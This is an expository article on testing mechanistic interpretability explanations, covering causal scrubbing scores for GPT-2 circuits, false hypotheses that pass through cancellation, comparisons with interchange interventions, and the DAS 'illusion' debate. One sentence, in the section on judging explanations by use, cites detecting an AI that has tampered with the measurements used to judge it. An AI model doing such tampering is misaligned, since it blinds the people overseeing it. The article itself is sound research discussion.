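Alexandre Variengien co-wrote the GPT-2 study of indirect object identification and later applied causal scrubbing to its circuit at Redwood Research. The task is to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". He and his co-authors had found 26 attention heads that together make GPT-2 small prefer "Mary" to "John". When they fixed everything outside this circuit at its average, 87% of the preference remained.

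Causal scrubbing gave much lower scores. Variengien replaced activations outside the permitted paths with activations from a sentence that had the same structure but different names. The first experiment scrubbed the attention heads outside the circuit but let all the MLPs contribute, since the original study had not tried to explain them. This preserved 50% of the preference. The second experiment kept only the direct connections between heads inside the circuit, with some MLPs allowed at its edges, and preserved 22%.

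Variengien reported these results as 50% ± 57 and 22% ± 64. The margins are standard deviations across 100 sentences, and they show that the scrubbed model's behavior varies widely from one sentence to the next. The averages themselves are uncertain by only about six points. If the results for individual sentences roughly follow a bell curve, the scrubbed model gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in about a fifth of the sentences in the first experiment and more than a third in the second.

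Variengien gave two reasons for the gap between 87% and 50%. First, replacing activations with resampled ones does more damage here than replacing them with averages. Second, causal scrubbing tests paths, whereas the original test kept or removed whole heads. Heads in the circuit could therefore pass useful information to each other in the original test, even along connections that the explanation doesn't mention.

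He concluded that the explanation was less complete than the 87% had led him to think, but that the new scores were not low enough to seriously undermine the study's claims. His best guess was that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for describing how GPT-2 does the task, but that many more paths matter. This reading is reasonable because the 87% measures how much of the task the circuit can do when the rest of the model is held fixed, while the lower scores measure how much is lost when only the named paths carry the information.

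### Modular addition

Explanations of very small networks have done better under causal scrubbing. One researcher wrote a separate implementation to check the account of modular addition by Nanda and others, in which the network relies on a few key frequencies. In a comment on Redwood Research's post, the researcher reported that the account "held up quite well" but gave no score. Two other researchers used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles.

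*From Groups to Rings* (2026) gets more precise evidence about networks of this kind by using interchange interventions on transformers trained on 11 systems of modular arithmetic. Some of these systems split into independent components. For example, pairs of numbers can be added and multiplied one coordinate at a time. The hypothesis is that a trained network handles each component separately, so a researcher can swap one without disturbing the others. Interchange intervention accuracy was at least 97% in all 11 systems. The networks' errors stayed within a single component 3.8 times as often as expected by chance.

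Modular arithmetic is an unusually favourable case because a network trained only on that task is unlikely to learn unrelated computations. GPT-2 learned to complete names while also learning to predict many other kinds of text, so many more of its components can influence which name it predicts.

### Networks built to be interpretable

One way to make explanations more complete is to train networks that are easier to explain. Gao and colleagues tried this with weight-sparse transformers, but even those models' circuits don't meet the standard of causal scrubbing. The team used a severe form of resampling, so it's unclear how the circuits would score on Redwood Research's scale.

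Studying one of these circuits still led to a useful prediction. The circuit counts brackets in Python code to determine whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The team found that the network averages a signal from the opening brackets over the preceding text, and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. If so, a long enough list should dilute the average and make the network mistake a nested list for a simple one, which happened when the team tried such inputs.

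### How much does an explanation need to recover?

When Redwood Research published causal scrubbing, Neel Nanda welcomed it but worried that it "sets the bar too high" for accepting a circuit. The argument for a high bar is that causal scrubbing makes only replacements the hypothesis permits, so if they hurt the model's performance, some part of the hypothesis is wrong or missing. Nanda's worry is about what to conclude from such a failure, since a hypothesis can be wrong in some details and still identify the main mechanism.

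Some months later, Buck Shlegeris wrote in a comment on Redwood Research's post that he had been wrong to think he knew how to interpret the scores. He could not tell whether they meant that an explanation was basically wrong or mostly right with minor omissions. He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95%, but he regarded the ones tested so far as only partially correct. He thought they might be good enough to use in AI safety, or so incomplete that they were almost useless.

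Shlegeris recalled the scores for parentheses and induction as "numbers like 20% and 50%". Neither matches the published overall scores, which range from 72% to 93% for parentheses and from 35% to 91% for induction. His figures are closer to the results for indirect object identification. The explanations scored better than he remembered, but all the published scores are below 95%.

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), Ryan Greenblatt, who co-developed causal scrubbing, suggested that explanations of large models should score about 99%. He set the bar this high because simple patterns account for most of a language model's performance. He estimated that if an explanation of GPT-4 recovered less than 98% of the model's advantage over a predictor based on simple word statistics, the explained part would perform no better than GPT-3.5. An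 explanation that scored 90% could therefore leave out everything that makes GPT-4 more capable than GPT-3.5, including anything dangerous.

If a model has a loss of 2.1 on a task where random guessing has a loss of 10, and scrubbing raises the model's loss to 2.6, the hypothesis recovers 94% of the model's improvement over random guessing. But a model a hundredth of the size might also have a loss of 2.6, in which case the hypothesis might explain only what the smaller model can also do.

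Nanda called Greenblatt's point compelling but doubted that an explanation needed to recover 99% of a model's overall performance. He argued that the important differences between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 probably come from a few crucial places where GPT-4 gets the answer right, rather than from a slight improvement everywhere. An explanation could cover one of those places without reaching 99%. He also expected models to consist largely of many simple rules that interact in messy ways, which would make 99% very hard to reach.

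The two sides also disagreed about what causes the missing performance. Nanda suspected that some of it comes from "clumsiness in our ablations", because replacing an activation can disturb a model in ways unrelated to the hypothesis. A Redwood Research participant saw no reason to blame the replacements when the explanation itself might be importantly wrong. Nanda agreed that it would be very bad if the unexplained half contained a different algorithm. A percentage alone can't show which is responsible, because a missing mechanism and a clumsy replacement can lower it by the same amount.

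Even Nanda's example of a well-explained component fell far short of 99%. Researchers had studied an attention head in GPT-2 small that reduces the model's tendency to repeat earlier words. They could account for 77% of its effect on ordinary text, but only 30–40% with a more specific explanation. The score for the parentheses explanation had also fallen when it became more detailed.

In the comments on the dialogue, John Wentworth defended a threshold of about 99%. He argued that good science means finding a small set of variables that almost completely determines an outcome, which lets researchers rule out everything else. Rohin Shah replied that interpretability researchers were already looking for such sets, but that nobody could reach 99% while keeping the explanation meaningfully small, even for a single behaviour. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the explanations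 Greenblatt wanted exist.

### Judging explanations by their use

Because he doubted the scores, Shlegeris suggested judging explanations by what people can do with them. Researchers could still use causal scrubbing to search for better explanations, but they would then check whether an explanation helped with a practical task, such as finding inputs that fool the model. He compared this to how companies train language models to predict text but judge them by whether they write well.

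The indirect object study had already included a test of this kind. According to that study, GPT-2 picks out the name that has appeared only once, so repeating that name should confuse it. *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification in GPT-2 small* (2022) gives the example of a text that introduces David and Elizabeth, adds that David had a good day, and then has Elizabeth give a bone to someone. GPT-2 can wrongly name Elizabeth as the recipient. Adding sentences like the one about David's day raised the share of prompts on which GPT-2 preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%.

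The circuit behind this prediction scored 50% and 22% under causal scrubbing, so an explanation can be quite incomplete and still be useful. But the prediction depends only on the claim that the model looks for the name that hasn't been repeated, so it provides little evidence about the roles of the 26 heads. The team also acknowledged that they could have found such sentences without the circuit, although one author needed only an hour with it. A practical test is most informative if it also measures how well people do without the explanation.

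Shlegeris later went further and gave up on faithful explanations. In a review of Redwood Research's work, he still called loss recovered the most reasonable measure of how much of a behaviour an explanation covers. But he thought the paper's main contribution was its negative results, which had led the team to abandon interpretability within months. He believed nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of anything beyond a toy model, and saw little value in measuring faithfulness if it was out of reach. He wanted researchers who study model internals to work on tasks such as detecting when an AI has tampered with the measurements people use to judge it.

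He also suggested that few others had adopted causal scrubbing because it is somewhat annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad, deservedly, he thought. Another researcher replied that people had used it with reasonable success on many tiny models, but agreed that the consistently low scores had discouraged wider use.

Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, has also lowered his ambitions. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, says Nanda went from hoping to reverse-engineer models completely to seeing interpretability as one useful tool among many.

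## Wrong hypotheses that pass, and cases where the two tests disagree

The low scores in these studies raise the worry that causal scrubbing penalizes nearly correct explanations too heavily. It can also give a false explanation a perfect score. Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, looked for such cases in small computational graphs that they wrote themselves, so they knew what each graph computed and could tell which hypotheses were true.

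Scrubbing worked well in the team's first experiment, where the graph adds four random digits from left to right, as ((*x*₀ + *x*₁) + *x*₂) + *x*₃. They tested 24 hypotheses, one for each order of adding the digits. The squared error after scrubbing was 0 for the true order, compared with 68.2 for shuffled labels, and it rose with the number of incorrect steps in the hypothesis. Exchanging *x*₀ and *x*₁ made no difference, because the first step adds the same two digits either way.

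All 24 orders give the same total, but swaps can distinguish them. Suppose the hypothesis is that the graph first computes *x*₀ + *x*₂. This sum is 10 on both (4, 9, 6, 1) and (1, 0, 9, 5), so under the hypothesis, swapping the result of the first step between them shouldn't change either output. But the first step actually computes *x*₀ + *x*₁, which is 13 on one input and 1 on the other. After the swap, the graph returns 1 + 6 + 1 = 8 for (4, 9, 6, 1) instead of 20.

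### Errors that cancel

The team then found false hypotheses that causal scrubbing accepts. In the simplest case, the input is two bits and the label is their XOR (1 if exactly one of them is 1). The network returns the first bit, so it is wrong half the time. The hypothesis is that the network returns the second bit, so causal scrubbing may replace an input with any other that has the same second bit.

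| Input | Label | Network's answer | Error | Average error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Scrubbing makes the network worse on two inputs and better on the other two, and the average loss stays at 0.5. Scheurer and colleagues call this *cancellation*. They count the result as 100% of the loss recovered, although the formula for loss recovered gives 0/0 here because the network does no better than it would with shuffled labels.

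Their other example avoids this problem. The inputs are lists of numbers whose last entry is 1 or −1 at random, while the rest are random digits. The label is the sum of the list, but the network always returns the sum plus 2, so its average error is 2. With shuffled labels, the error is 6. The hypothesis is that the last entry doesn't matter, so scrubbing replaces it with the last entry of a random list:

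- In half of the cases, the new entry equals the old one, and the error stays at 2.
- In a quarter, −1 replaces 1. The network's answer falls by 2, which happens to correct its mistake, and the error is 0.
- In the remaining quarter, 1 replaces −1, and the error is 4.

The average is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss even though the network uses the entry every time. With squared instead of absolute error, the loss would rise from 4 to 6, but the hypothesis would still recover about 96%.

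Cancellation requires a network that makes mistakes. If the network in this example returned the correct sum, the same hypothesis would raise its error from 0 to 1, because no answer could improve to offset those that got worse. The team therefore advises particular caution with networks that do poorly on the task. Cancellation can also occur in language models, because nobody can predict the next word of ordinary text perfectly, so their loss is never zero.

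A hypothesis can even make the scrubbed network perform better than the original by supplying answers that the network can't compute. Redwood Research gives the example of a game in which a network either guesses a bit that it cannot compute or outputs "I don't know", which always scores 0. A right guess scores 2 in easy rounds and 10 in hard ones, while a wrong guess scores −1 in easy rounds and −20 in hard ones. The best strategy is to guess in easy rounds and output "I don't know" in hard ones, for an average score of 0.25.

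Suppose a researcher claims that the network guesses in easy rounds but answers correctly in hard ones. For a hard round whose answer is 1, causal scrubbing can use the network's output from any round where the hypothesized output is 1. Half of these are easy rounds where the network guessed 1, and using that guess in the hard round scores 10. Scrubbing therefore raises the average score from 0.25 to about 2.6.

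Interchange interventions would reject all three hypotheses because this test compares the network's output with the algorithm's on each run. In the XOR example, the two outputs differ on 01 and 10 even before any swap. Causal scrubbing uses the algorithm only to determine which swaps are allowed, and doesn't check the algorithm's output.

### What a single node leaves open

A hypothesis can also pass both tests and still leave a reader with a false belief about the network. Scheurer and colleagues wrote a graph that takes two numbers from 1 to 9 and checks whether 1/*x*₀ < 1/*x*₁. Their hypothesis had a single node that checks whether *x*₀ > *x*₁. The scrubbed error was 0, compared with 0.49 for random labels. The two checks always agree for positive numbers, so they are extensionally equivalent. Strictly speaking, the hypothesis is true, because the node specifies only that some part of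 the network computes a function with these outputs. But a reader could wrongly conclude that the network compares the numbers directly.

As a reader of the post pointed out, the two checks disagree when one number is positive and the other negative. For 2 and −3, *x*₀ > *x*₁ is true, but 1/2 < −1/3 is false. A test that used only positive numbers would not detect this disagreement, which could matter on new inputs.

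A hypothesis with one node labelled "sorts the list" passes whether the network uses mergesort or quicksort. Mergesort sorts each half of a list and then merges the halves. Quicksort picks one item, separates the smaller items from the larger ones, and sorts each group. Interchange interventions on that node can't distinguish the two methods, because swapping in the sorted list from another input has the same effect in both cases. A more specific hypothesis would include the intermediate steps, such as mergesort's sorted halves.

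Splitting the node gives us intermediate results that we can test by swapping. Suppose the network uses mergesort, and a site *L* holds the sorted first half of the list. A researcher thinks the network uses quicksort, and that *L* holds the items smaller than the list's first item. Those items are 1 and 2 for both (3, 1, 4, 2) and (3, 4, 1, 2), so if the researcher is right, swapping *L* between the two lists shouldn't change the output. But *L* holds (1, 3) on the first list and (3, 4) on the second. If we run the network on (3, 1, 4, 2) with *L* taken from the other list, it merges (3, 4) with (2, 4) and returns (2, 3, 4, 4) instead of (1, 2, 3, 4), so the quicksort hypothesis fails.

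Each of the new nodes still allows any method of computing its own result, so a hypothesis can always be vague at some finer level. (Whole algorithms with several nodes can also be indistinguishable, which is a harder problem.)

### Correlated features and missing parts

Two different features can have the same value on every input in a dataset. Suppose a component checks whether *x*₁ > 3, but no input in the dataset has 4 or 5 as its first number. The wrong hypothesis that it checks whether *x*₁ > 5 then permits the same swaps in causal scrubbing as the correct one. Interchange interventions can't distinguish the two hypotheses either, because both versions of the algorithm predict the same output for every swap. The only solution is to add inputs on which the features differ.

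Features that usually agree, but not always, are easier to separate, but the penalty for confusing them can be small. In the earlier example with random digits, the network answers whether *x*₁ > 3 or *x*₂ > 3. A hypothesis that puts the first threshold at 4 still recovers 76% of the loss.

Redwood Research describes two further ways an incomplete hypothesis can look complete. One involves components that weaken the effect of a heuristic that doesn't always apply. GPT-2 small, for instance, has attention heads that copy a name to the output and others that counteract them. On inputs where copying is correct, the opposing heads only make the output worse, so an explanation that omits them makes the copying heads look more useful than they are.

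For example, suppose the copying heads raise the right name's score by 3, the opposing heads lower it by 1, and a component that nobody has noticed raises it by 1, for a total of 3. A researcher whose hypothesis includes only the copying heads will resample everything else, so the other components will act on unrelated names. The right name's score will still be 3, and the explanation will seem complete even though it leaves out the other components.

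The other way involves errors that occur together. Suppose two components of a network each add an error of 1 or −1 to its answer, and the two errors are always equal. The total error is then 2 or −2, and the squared error is 4. If scrubbing draws the two components from different inputs, their errors cancel half of the time, and the average squared error falls to 2. The hypothesis could then contain another mistake that adds 2 to this average and still score as well as a correct hypothesis. This resembles the unjustified rise in the parenthesis checker's score when the team mixed terms from several sequences.

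### Comparing results input by input

Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at the loss on individual inputs, which researchers at Redwood had also started to do. In the XOR example, every input's loss changes by 0.5. In the sum example, the average error falls from 2 to 1 for lists that end in 1 and rises from 2 to 3 for lists that end in −1. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) points out that the same intervention often has different effects on similar inputs, which is another reason to look beyond averages.

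A reader suggested comparing the scrubbed network's outputs with the intact network's, without using the labels. One of causal scrubbing's developers repeated the team's argument that an explanation shouldn't have to cover noise, and added that understanding the noise wouldn't help predict whether the network's method will work elsewhere.

The reader replied that a mechanism with no net effect on one dataset can be crucial on another. For example, a leftover circuit that memorised training examples might average out to harmless noise in testing but cause wrong answers on new data. This seems the stronger argument when the goal is to predict how a network will behave on unfamiliar inputs, because a researcher can't know which apparent noise will stay harmless. Comparing outputs would at least show that something is missing, and the researcher could then decide whether it matters.

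### An adversary who adds detail

The same developer later regretted presenting causal scrubbing as a test of hypotheses, and thought it would have been better to describe it as a way to derive one demanding prediction from a hypothesis, since true predictions can follow from false hypotheses. A hypothesis that permits many swaps also implies many other predictions, some of which may be false.

Redwood Research proposed using an adversary to find wrong hypotheses that pass. The adversary adds whichever details change the hypothesis's score most. Each detail rules out some swaps, since the combined hypothesis allows only swaps that both the original and the addition allow. If the original already includes everything that matters, the additions should make little difference to the score.

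This works on most of the examples above:

- The adversary adds the opposing heads to the explanation of name copying. The right name's score falls from 3 to 2, which shows that something else contributes to the intact network's 3.
- For the two matching errors, the adversary requires both components to come from the same input, and the squared error returns to 4.
- In the guessing game, the adversary allows swaps only between rounds of the same difficulty, and the average score falls back to 0.25.
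- In the XOR example, the adversary adds that the first bit matters when the second bit is 1. The inputs 01 and 11 then keep their original error of 1, while the other two still have an error of 0.5, so the average rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

But it can't expose the false hypothesis about the sum. The error there, 2 plus the new last entry minus the old one, is never negative. However much detail the adversary adds, causal scrubbing still draws the new entries from the same distribution as the old ones, so the difference between them averages to zero.

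Commenters on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* also discussed replacing random swaps with the most damaging ones a hypothesis allows. Doing this separately for each input raises the average error from 2 to 3 in the sum example and from 0.5 to 1 in the XOR example. Scheurer's team agreed that a worst-case score would avoid cancellation, but expected it to be less informative about how wrong a hypothesis is. A single damaging swap could make a nearly correct hypothesis score as badly as a useless one.

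Nobody has turned the adversary into a reliable procedure. Researchers may rewrite the network's graph before testing it, so an adversary might need a different rewriting from the one in the original hypothesis. Redwood Research didn't know how to combine two graphs with incompatible shapes. It also suspected that no efficient method could reject every false explanation. In its view, an explanation of a network is like an argument that a later argument can overturn, rather than a proof that can be checked once and for all.

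### Where the tests disagree

Interchange interventions are probably not simply the stricter test, although the examples of cancellation might suggest it. In *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) show that a hypothesis that satisfies the full commuting condition of causal abstraction also passes the output test with interchange interventions. Otherwise, they think each method probably accepts some hypotheses that the other rejects, though they hadn't written out an example for every pair.

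Causal scrubbing is more lenient because it never changes the value of a variable in the hypothesized algorithm. A hypothesis can exploit this by claiming that each part of the network simply carries its input forward. Take a network that adds three numbers, and a hypothesis that both of its sites store all three:

```
network:     L1 = a + b        L2 = c            output = L1 + L2
hypothesis:  L1 = (a, b, c)    L2 = (a, b, c)    output = sum of the numbers at L1
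```

Two inputs agree on (*a*, *b*, *c*) only if they are the same input. Causal scrubbing therefore replaces every activation with an identical one, so the hypothesis scores 100%. An interchange intervention refutes the hypothesis. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and *L*1 taken from (4, 5, 7), the hypothesis predicts 16, but the network returns 9 + 3 = 12.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) uses hypotheses of this kind. It presents ACDC, an algorithm that searches for circuits by testing many small hypotheses about which connections matter. In these hypotheses, each important node has a different value for every input, so ACDC never replaces its activation with one from an equivalent input. It replaces only the activations of unimportant nodes, taking them all from one other input. This is a reasonable way to find a circuit, because the test can still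 refute the claim that those nodes are unimportant. But passing the test is no evidence about what the important nodes compute.

A researcher can detect an empty hypothesis by checking how much it lets scrubbing randomise. In the example above, each step passes on everything it receives, so scrubbing adds no randomness. Redwood Research considered rewarding specific explanations by limiting how much randomness a hypothesis may rule out, but hadn't settled on a method. A commenter on the comparison said that causal scrubbing doesn't need to be restricted to swaps that preserve every value, but that nobody had yet written up a version without this restriction.

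### Swapping several things at once

Causal scrubbing can also be the stricter test, because it replaces so much in a single run. Jenner and colleagues illustrate the value of simultaneous swaps with a network that checks whether a number *x* is between 5 and 10. Five identical nodes each make the whole check, and the output is the majority view. The hypothesis divides the work differently:

```
network:     five nodes check 5 ≤ x ≤ 10
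             output = true if at least three are true
hypothesis:  two nodes check x ≥ 5, two check x ≤ 10, one checks both
             output = true if at least four are true
```

Swapping any one node never changes the network's output, because the other four still form a majority. The hypothesis predicts this correctly for every node and every pair of inputs, so it would have passed early interchange intervention tests, which set one variable at a time.

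Causal scrubbing rejects the hypothesis. If the dataset consists of the numbers 1, 7 and 18, the intact network outputs "true" a third of the time, and the scrubbed network only 23% of the time. For example, 7 and 18 are both at least 5, so the hypothesis permits swapping them at two of the nodes, but those nodes output "false" on 18. Newer interchange interventions, which can set several variables from different sources, also reject the hypothesis. If we run the network on 7, but set the two *x* ≥ 5 nodes to their values on 18 and one of the *x* ≤ 10 nodes to its value on 1, the algorithm still predicts "true", but three of the network's five nodes now output "false".

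A gap remains even then, because of treeification, which gives each path through the network its own copy of the input. Suppose the input consists of two random bits, *v* and *r*, and the correct output is *v*. A site *B* copies *r* and feeds both a second site, *C*, and the output:

```
network:     B = r
             C = v, if B equals the r in C's own input
             C = v, flipped if B is 1 and marked as coded, otherwise
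             output = C, flipped back if C is coded and B is 1
hypothesis:  C = v, output = C, and B is unimportant
```

An ordinary swap at *B* does no harm, because *C* and the output receive the same bit and any flip is undone. A swap at *C* works too, because *C* holds *v* on every ordinary input. Swapping both from different sources also works, so IIA is 100%.

Causal scrubbing gives *C* the value of *B* from one random input and gives the output the value of *B* from another. *C* uses the code half the time, and in half of those cases the output decodes it with the wrong bit, so a quarter of the answers are wrong. Shuffled labels would make half of them wrong, so the hypothesis recovers only 50% of the loss.

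The recursive interventions in the general theory of causal abstraction also close this gap, because they can copy *C* from a run in which *B* has already been replaced. Geiger and colleagues describe causal scrubbing as a series of recursive interchange interventions on every connection, in which the base and source agree on a variable of the algorithm. The disagreement therefore comes more from how the two methods are used than from the methods themselves.

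The stricter verdict is also debatable here. The network never uses its code on an ordinary input, so the hypothesis correctly describes its normal behaviour. A commenter on the comparison thought the main benefit of treeification was instead that it lets researchers state more precise hypotheses about which paths matter.

### Invented steps, and a test that checks them

Neither test can detect a step that a researcher has made up, as long as it never affects the output. Suppose a third site in the adding network is disconnected from the output in practice, because its outgoing weight is zero:

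```
network:     L1 = a + b    L2 = c    L3 = a − c     output = L1 + L2 + 0 × L3
hypothesis:  L1 = a + b    L2 = c    L3 = a × b     output = L1 + L2 + 0 × L3
```

The output stays the same whatever we put into *L*3, as the hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis therefore passes both tests, even though the product *a* × *b* is made up. A researcher could rule out such steps by preferring simpler hypotheses, but Jenner and colleagues doubt that this would catch everything that checking the intermediate steps would.

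Erik Jenner had proposed a test that does check them, *locally consistent abstractions*, based on a framework in his earlier *Research agenda*. The test looks at one step of the computation at a time. For every step, it requires that

$$\tau\big(N_v(z)\big) = A_v\big(\tau(z)\big)$$

Here *z* is the set of activations that feed the step, $N_v$ is what the network does with them, and $A_v$ is the matching rule in the algorithm. *τ* translates activations into the algorithm's variables, and translating before or after the step must give the same result, as in the commuting condition for causal abstraction. Researchers can learn *τ* from examples, but it has to leave the final output unchanged. Otherwise, *τ* could translate every answer into whatever the hypothesis predicted.

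This condition rules out the invented product. *L*3 has activation 1 on both (1, 2, 0) and (2, 3, 1), but *a* × *b* is 2 on the first input and 6 on the second, so no translation can recover *a* × *b* from the activation. The table below compares the three tests on the examples.

| False or incomplete hypothesis | Causal scrubbing | Interchange interventions | Locally consistent abstractions |
|---|---|---|---|
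| The network returns the second bit (XOR labels) | Accepts | Reject | Reject |
| Every site carries the whole input forward | Accepts | Reject | Reject |
| Five identical checks are three different ones | Rejects | Reject, if several sites change at once | Reject |
| *B* is unimportant | Rejects | Accept, unless recursive | Accept |
| *L*3 computes *a* × *b* | Accepts | Accept | Reject |
| Only one of two identical copies matters | Rejects | Reject | Accept |

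The last row shows a weakness of the local test. Suppose two sites both hold *a* + *b*, and the output is their average. A hypothesis that includes only one of them matches the network at every step on ordinary inputs, so the local test accepts it. But in an interchange intervention with (1, 2) as the base and that site's value taken from (4, 5), the hypothesis predicts 9, while the network returns 6, the average of 9 and 3. Causal scrubbing rejects the hypothesis too, because it resamples the copy that the hypothesis leaves out.

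*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks full causal abstraction as the strictest method, followed by locally consistent abstractions and then causal scrubbing. Full causal abstraction is the strictest if we set aside treeification. But the example with two copies passes the local test and fails causal scrubbing, so the local test is not always stricter than causal scrubbing.

The two tests can also disagree when small errors grow during the computation. Jenner and his co-authors imagine a network that simulates a double pendulum, in which tiny differences in motion soon become large. The hypothesis describes the same simulation with slightly less precise arithmetic. Each step is almost exactly right, so the local test reports a small error. But if we intervene early and compare the outputs much later, the hypothesis looks completely wrong. The local test is therefore a better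 check of whether the researcher has understood the mechanism, while the output test is more useful for checking whether the description can predict the final answer.

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) criticise causal scrubbing and IIA for not directly comparing intermediate results, and propose four conditions that should hold on nearly all inputs. For the first two, the network's activations are translated into the algorithm's terms and compared with the algorithm's values, once for each step on its own and once for all the steps up to that point. For the last two, parts of the network are replaced with the matching parts of the algorithm, whose results are translated back into activations, and the output should stay the same.

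The conditions cover the steps in combination as well as one by one because errors can add up. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole sequence could be wrong on up to half. The conditions have been applied to the known account of modular addition and to a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Checking them requires only a sample of inputs, without labels.

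However, such checks depend on which translations researchers allow. In the example with reciprocals, a translation could itself convert the activation 1/*x*₀ into *x*₀, so the network would seem to compare the original numbers. A linear translation can't do this, so requiring linearity lets the check distinguish the two accounts. But a stricter limit can also make the check reject a true hypothesis if the network stores a variable in a complicated form.

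Jenner and his co-authors expected the methods to agree in many practical cases. Researchers could require a hypothesis to pass all of them, but Jenner wasn't sure this would be an improvement, because stricter tests make acceptable explanations harder to find and often longer. He saw good reason for testing interventions far downstream when researchers plan to intervene on the network themselves. If they only want to predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, he thought it far from obvious which test to trust.

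## When a swap puts the network in a state it never reaches

Every swap builds an internal state from pieces of at least two inputs' activations. Resampling makes each piece realistic, because the network produced it on a real input, but the combination may never occur on any input. The output may then depend on a pathway that the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs. If so, a successful swap shows that a researcher can change the output by intervening at that location, but not that the network normally computes its answer there.

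*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that swaps can't easily avoid combining activations in ways that never occur on ordinary inputs. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its activations on ordinary inputs fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on the edge of the disc. Taking the first neuron's value from (1, 0) and the second's from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc.

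The only solid convex shapes that always contain the result of swapping neuron values between two of their points are boxes aligned with the neurons' axes. In such a box, each neuron can take any value in its range regardless of the others' values. DAS swaps rotated coordinates, so the box would have to align with the learned directions instead.

### How a dormant direction can produce the right answer

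In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show how an impossible combination can make a location seem to hold a variable that the network doesn't use there. Their construction needs only two dimensions:

- The first coordinate is 1 when the variable is true and −1 when it is false, but later layers ignore it. This direction is *disconnected*.
- The second coordinate would change the output, but it is 0 on every ordinary input. This direction is *dormant*.

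Let the base activation be (1, 0) and the source activation (−1, 0). Swapping the first coordinate doesn't change the output, because later layers ignore that coordinate. Swapping the second replaces 0 with 0, so the output stays the same. Swapping the whole activation gives (−1, 0), which also leaves the output unchanged.

But DAS can choose the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. A swap along it gives

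$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + \big((h_s - h_b)\cdot v\big)\,v = (1, 0) - (1, 1) = (0, -1)$$

The dormant coordinate is now −1, so the output changes. In the opposite swap, from a true source into a false base, the dormant coordinate becomes 1. The diagonal therefore behaves as if it held the variable, because the swap uses the disconnected coordinate's information about the source to change the dormant coordinate, which affects the output.

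The effect is proportional to cos *α* sin *α*, where *α* is the angle between the direction and the disconnected axis. This is greatest at 45°, so a method that searches for large effects will favour an equal mix of the two axes.

The team also built a small network that copies its input *x*. Its three hidden neurons hold (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so only the third neuron carries the signal to the output. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping the third neuron gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Swapping along the diagonal of the first two neurons gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1, which is also 5. Both alignments have an IIA of 100%.

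In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons at each position but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in its hidden layer are disconnected, meaning they don't affect the MLP's output. Some of them are likely to vary with any given variable in the residual stream, because the MLP reads from that stream. Other directions in the hidden layer can change the stream in almost any way. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect to find a misleading direction in most MLPs that lie between a component that writes a variable and one that reads it.

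### The order of two names in GPT-2

They tested this on indirect object identification, the task of completing "John gave a drink to" with the other name in the text. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 small signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use the signal to pick the right name. The layer 8 MLP lies between the two groups, but it contributed little to the task in earlier experiments.

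The team trained DAS to find a single direction for the order of the names, once in this MLP's hidden layer and once in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. A score above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average after the swap.

| What they swapped | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
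| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Disconnected part only | 0% | 13.9% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, swapping along the learned direction removed almost half of the preference for the right name, but most of this effect vanished without the direction's disconnected part. Swapping the MLP's whole activation slightly strengthened the preference. In the residual stream, all three corresponding swaps reversed it. No direction there is fully disconnected, so the team treated a direction as disconnected if three of the heads that pick the name don't use it to decide where to attend.

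The test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates, so overfitting alone doesn't explain these results. The MLP swap also removed 62% of the preference when it used 100 dimensions instead of one, so the results don't depend on restricting the swap to a single direction.

As a further control, the team trained DAS on the activations of an MLP with random weights and added the change caused by each swap to the real MLP's output. This reduced the preference even more than swapping along the direction in the real MLP had. A random MLP can't have learned to represent the order of the names, so a successful swap in an MLP is little evidence of what that MLP has learned.

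The residual-stream direction also closely matched the direction to which the name-picking heads' attention is most sensitive. Their cosine similarity was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions, so the residual-stream direction is evidently close to what the model uses. But Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that swapping along even this direction has a larger effect than swapping the whole activation, which means the swap still exaggerates the effect.

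The team found the same pattern for facts in GPT2-XL, a larger model. Swapping one direction in an MLP could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect disappeared when they removed the direction's disconnected part or swapped the whole MLP activation. They also showed that such a swap is nearly equivalent to a common fact-editing method that slightly changes an MLP's weights. This would explain why earlier researchers could edit a fact in layers that didn't seem to store it.

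### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept the geometry but reject the word "illusion". They see these directions as facts about how the network represents information. Activations normally vary in some directions that later layers ignore, so even a genuine direction can have a disconnected part.

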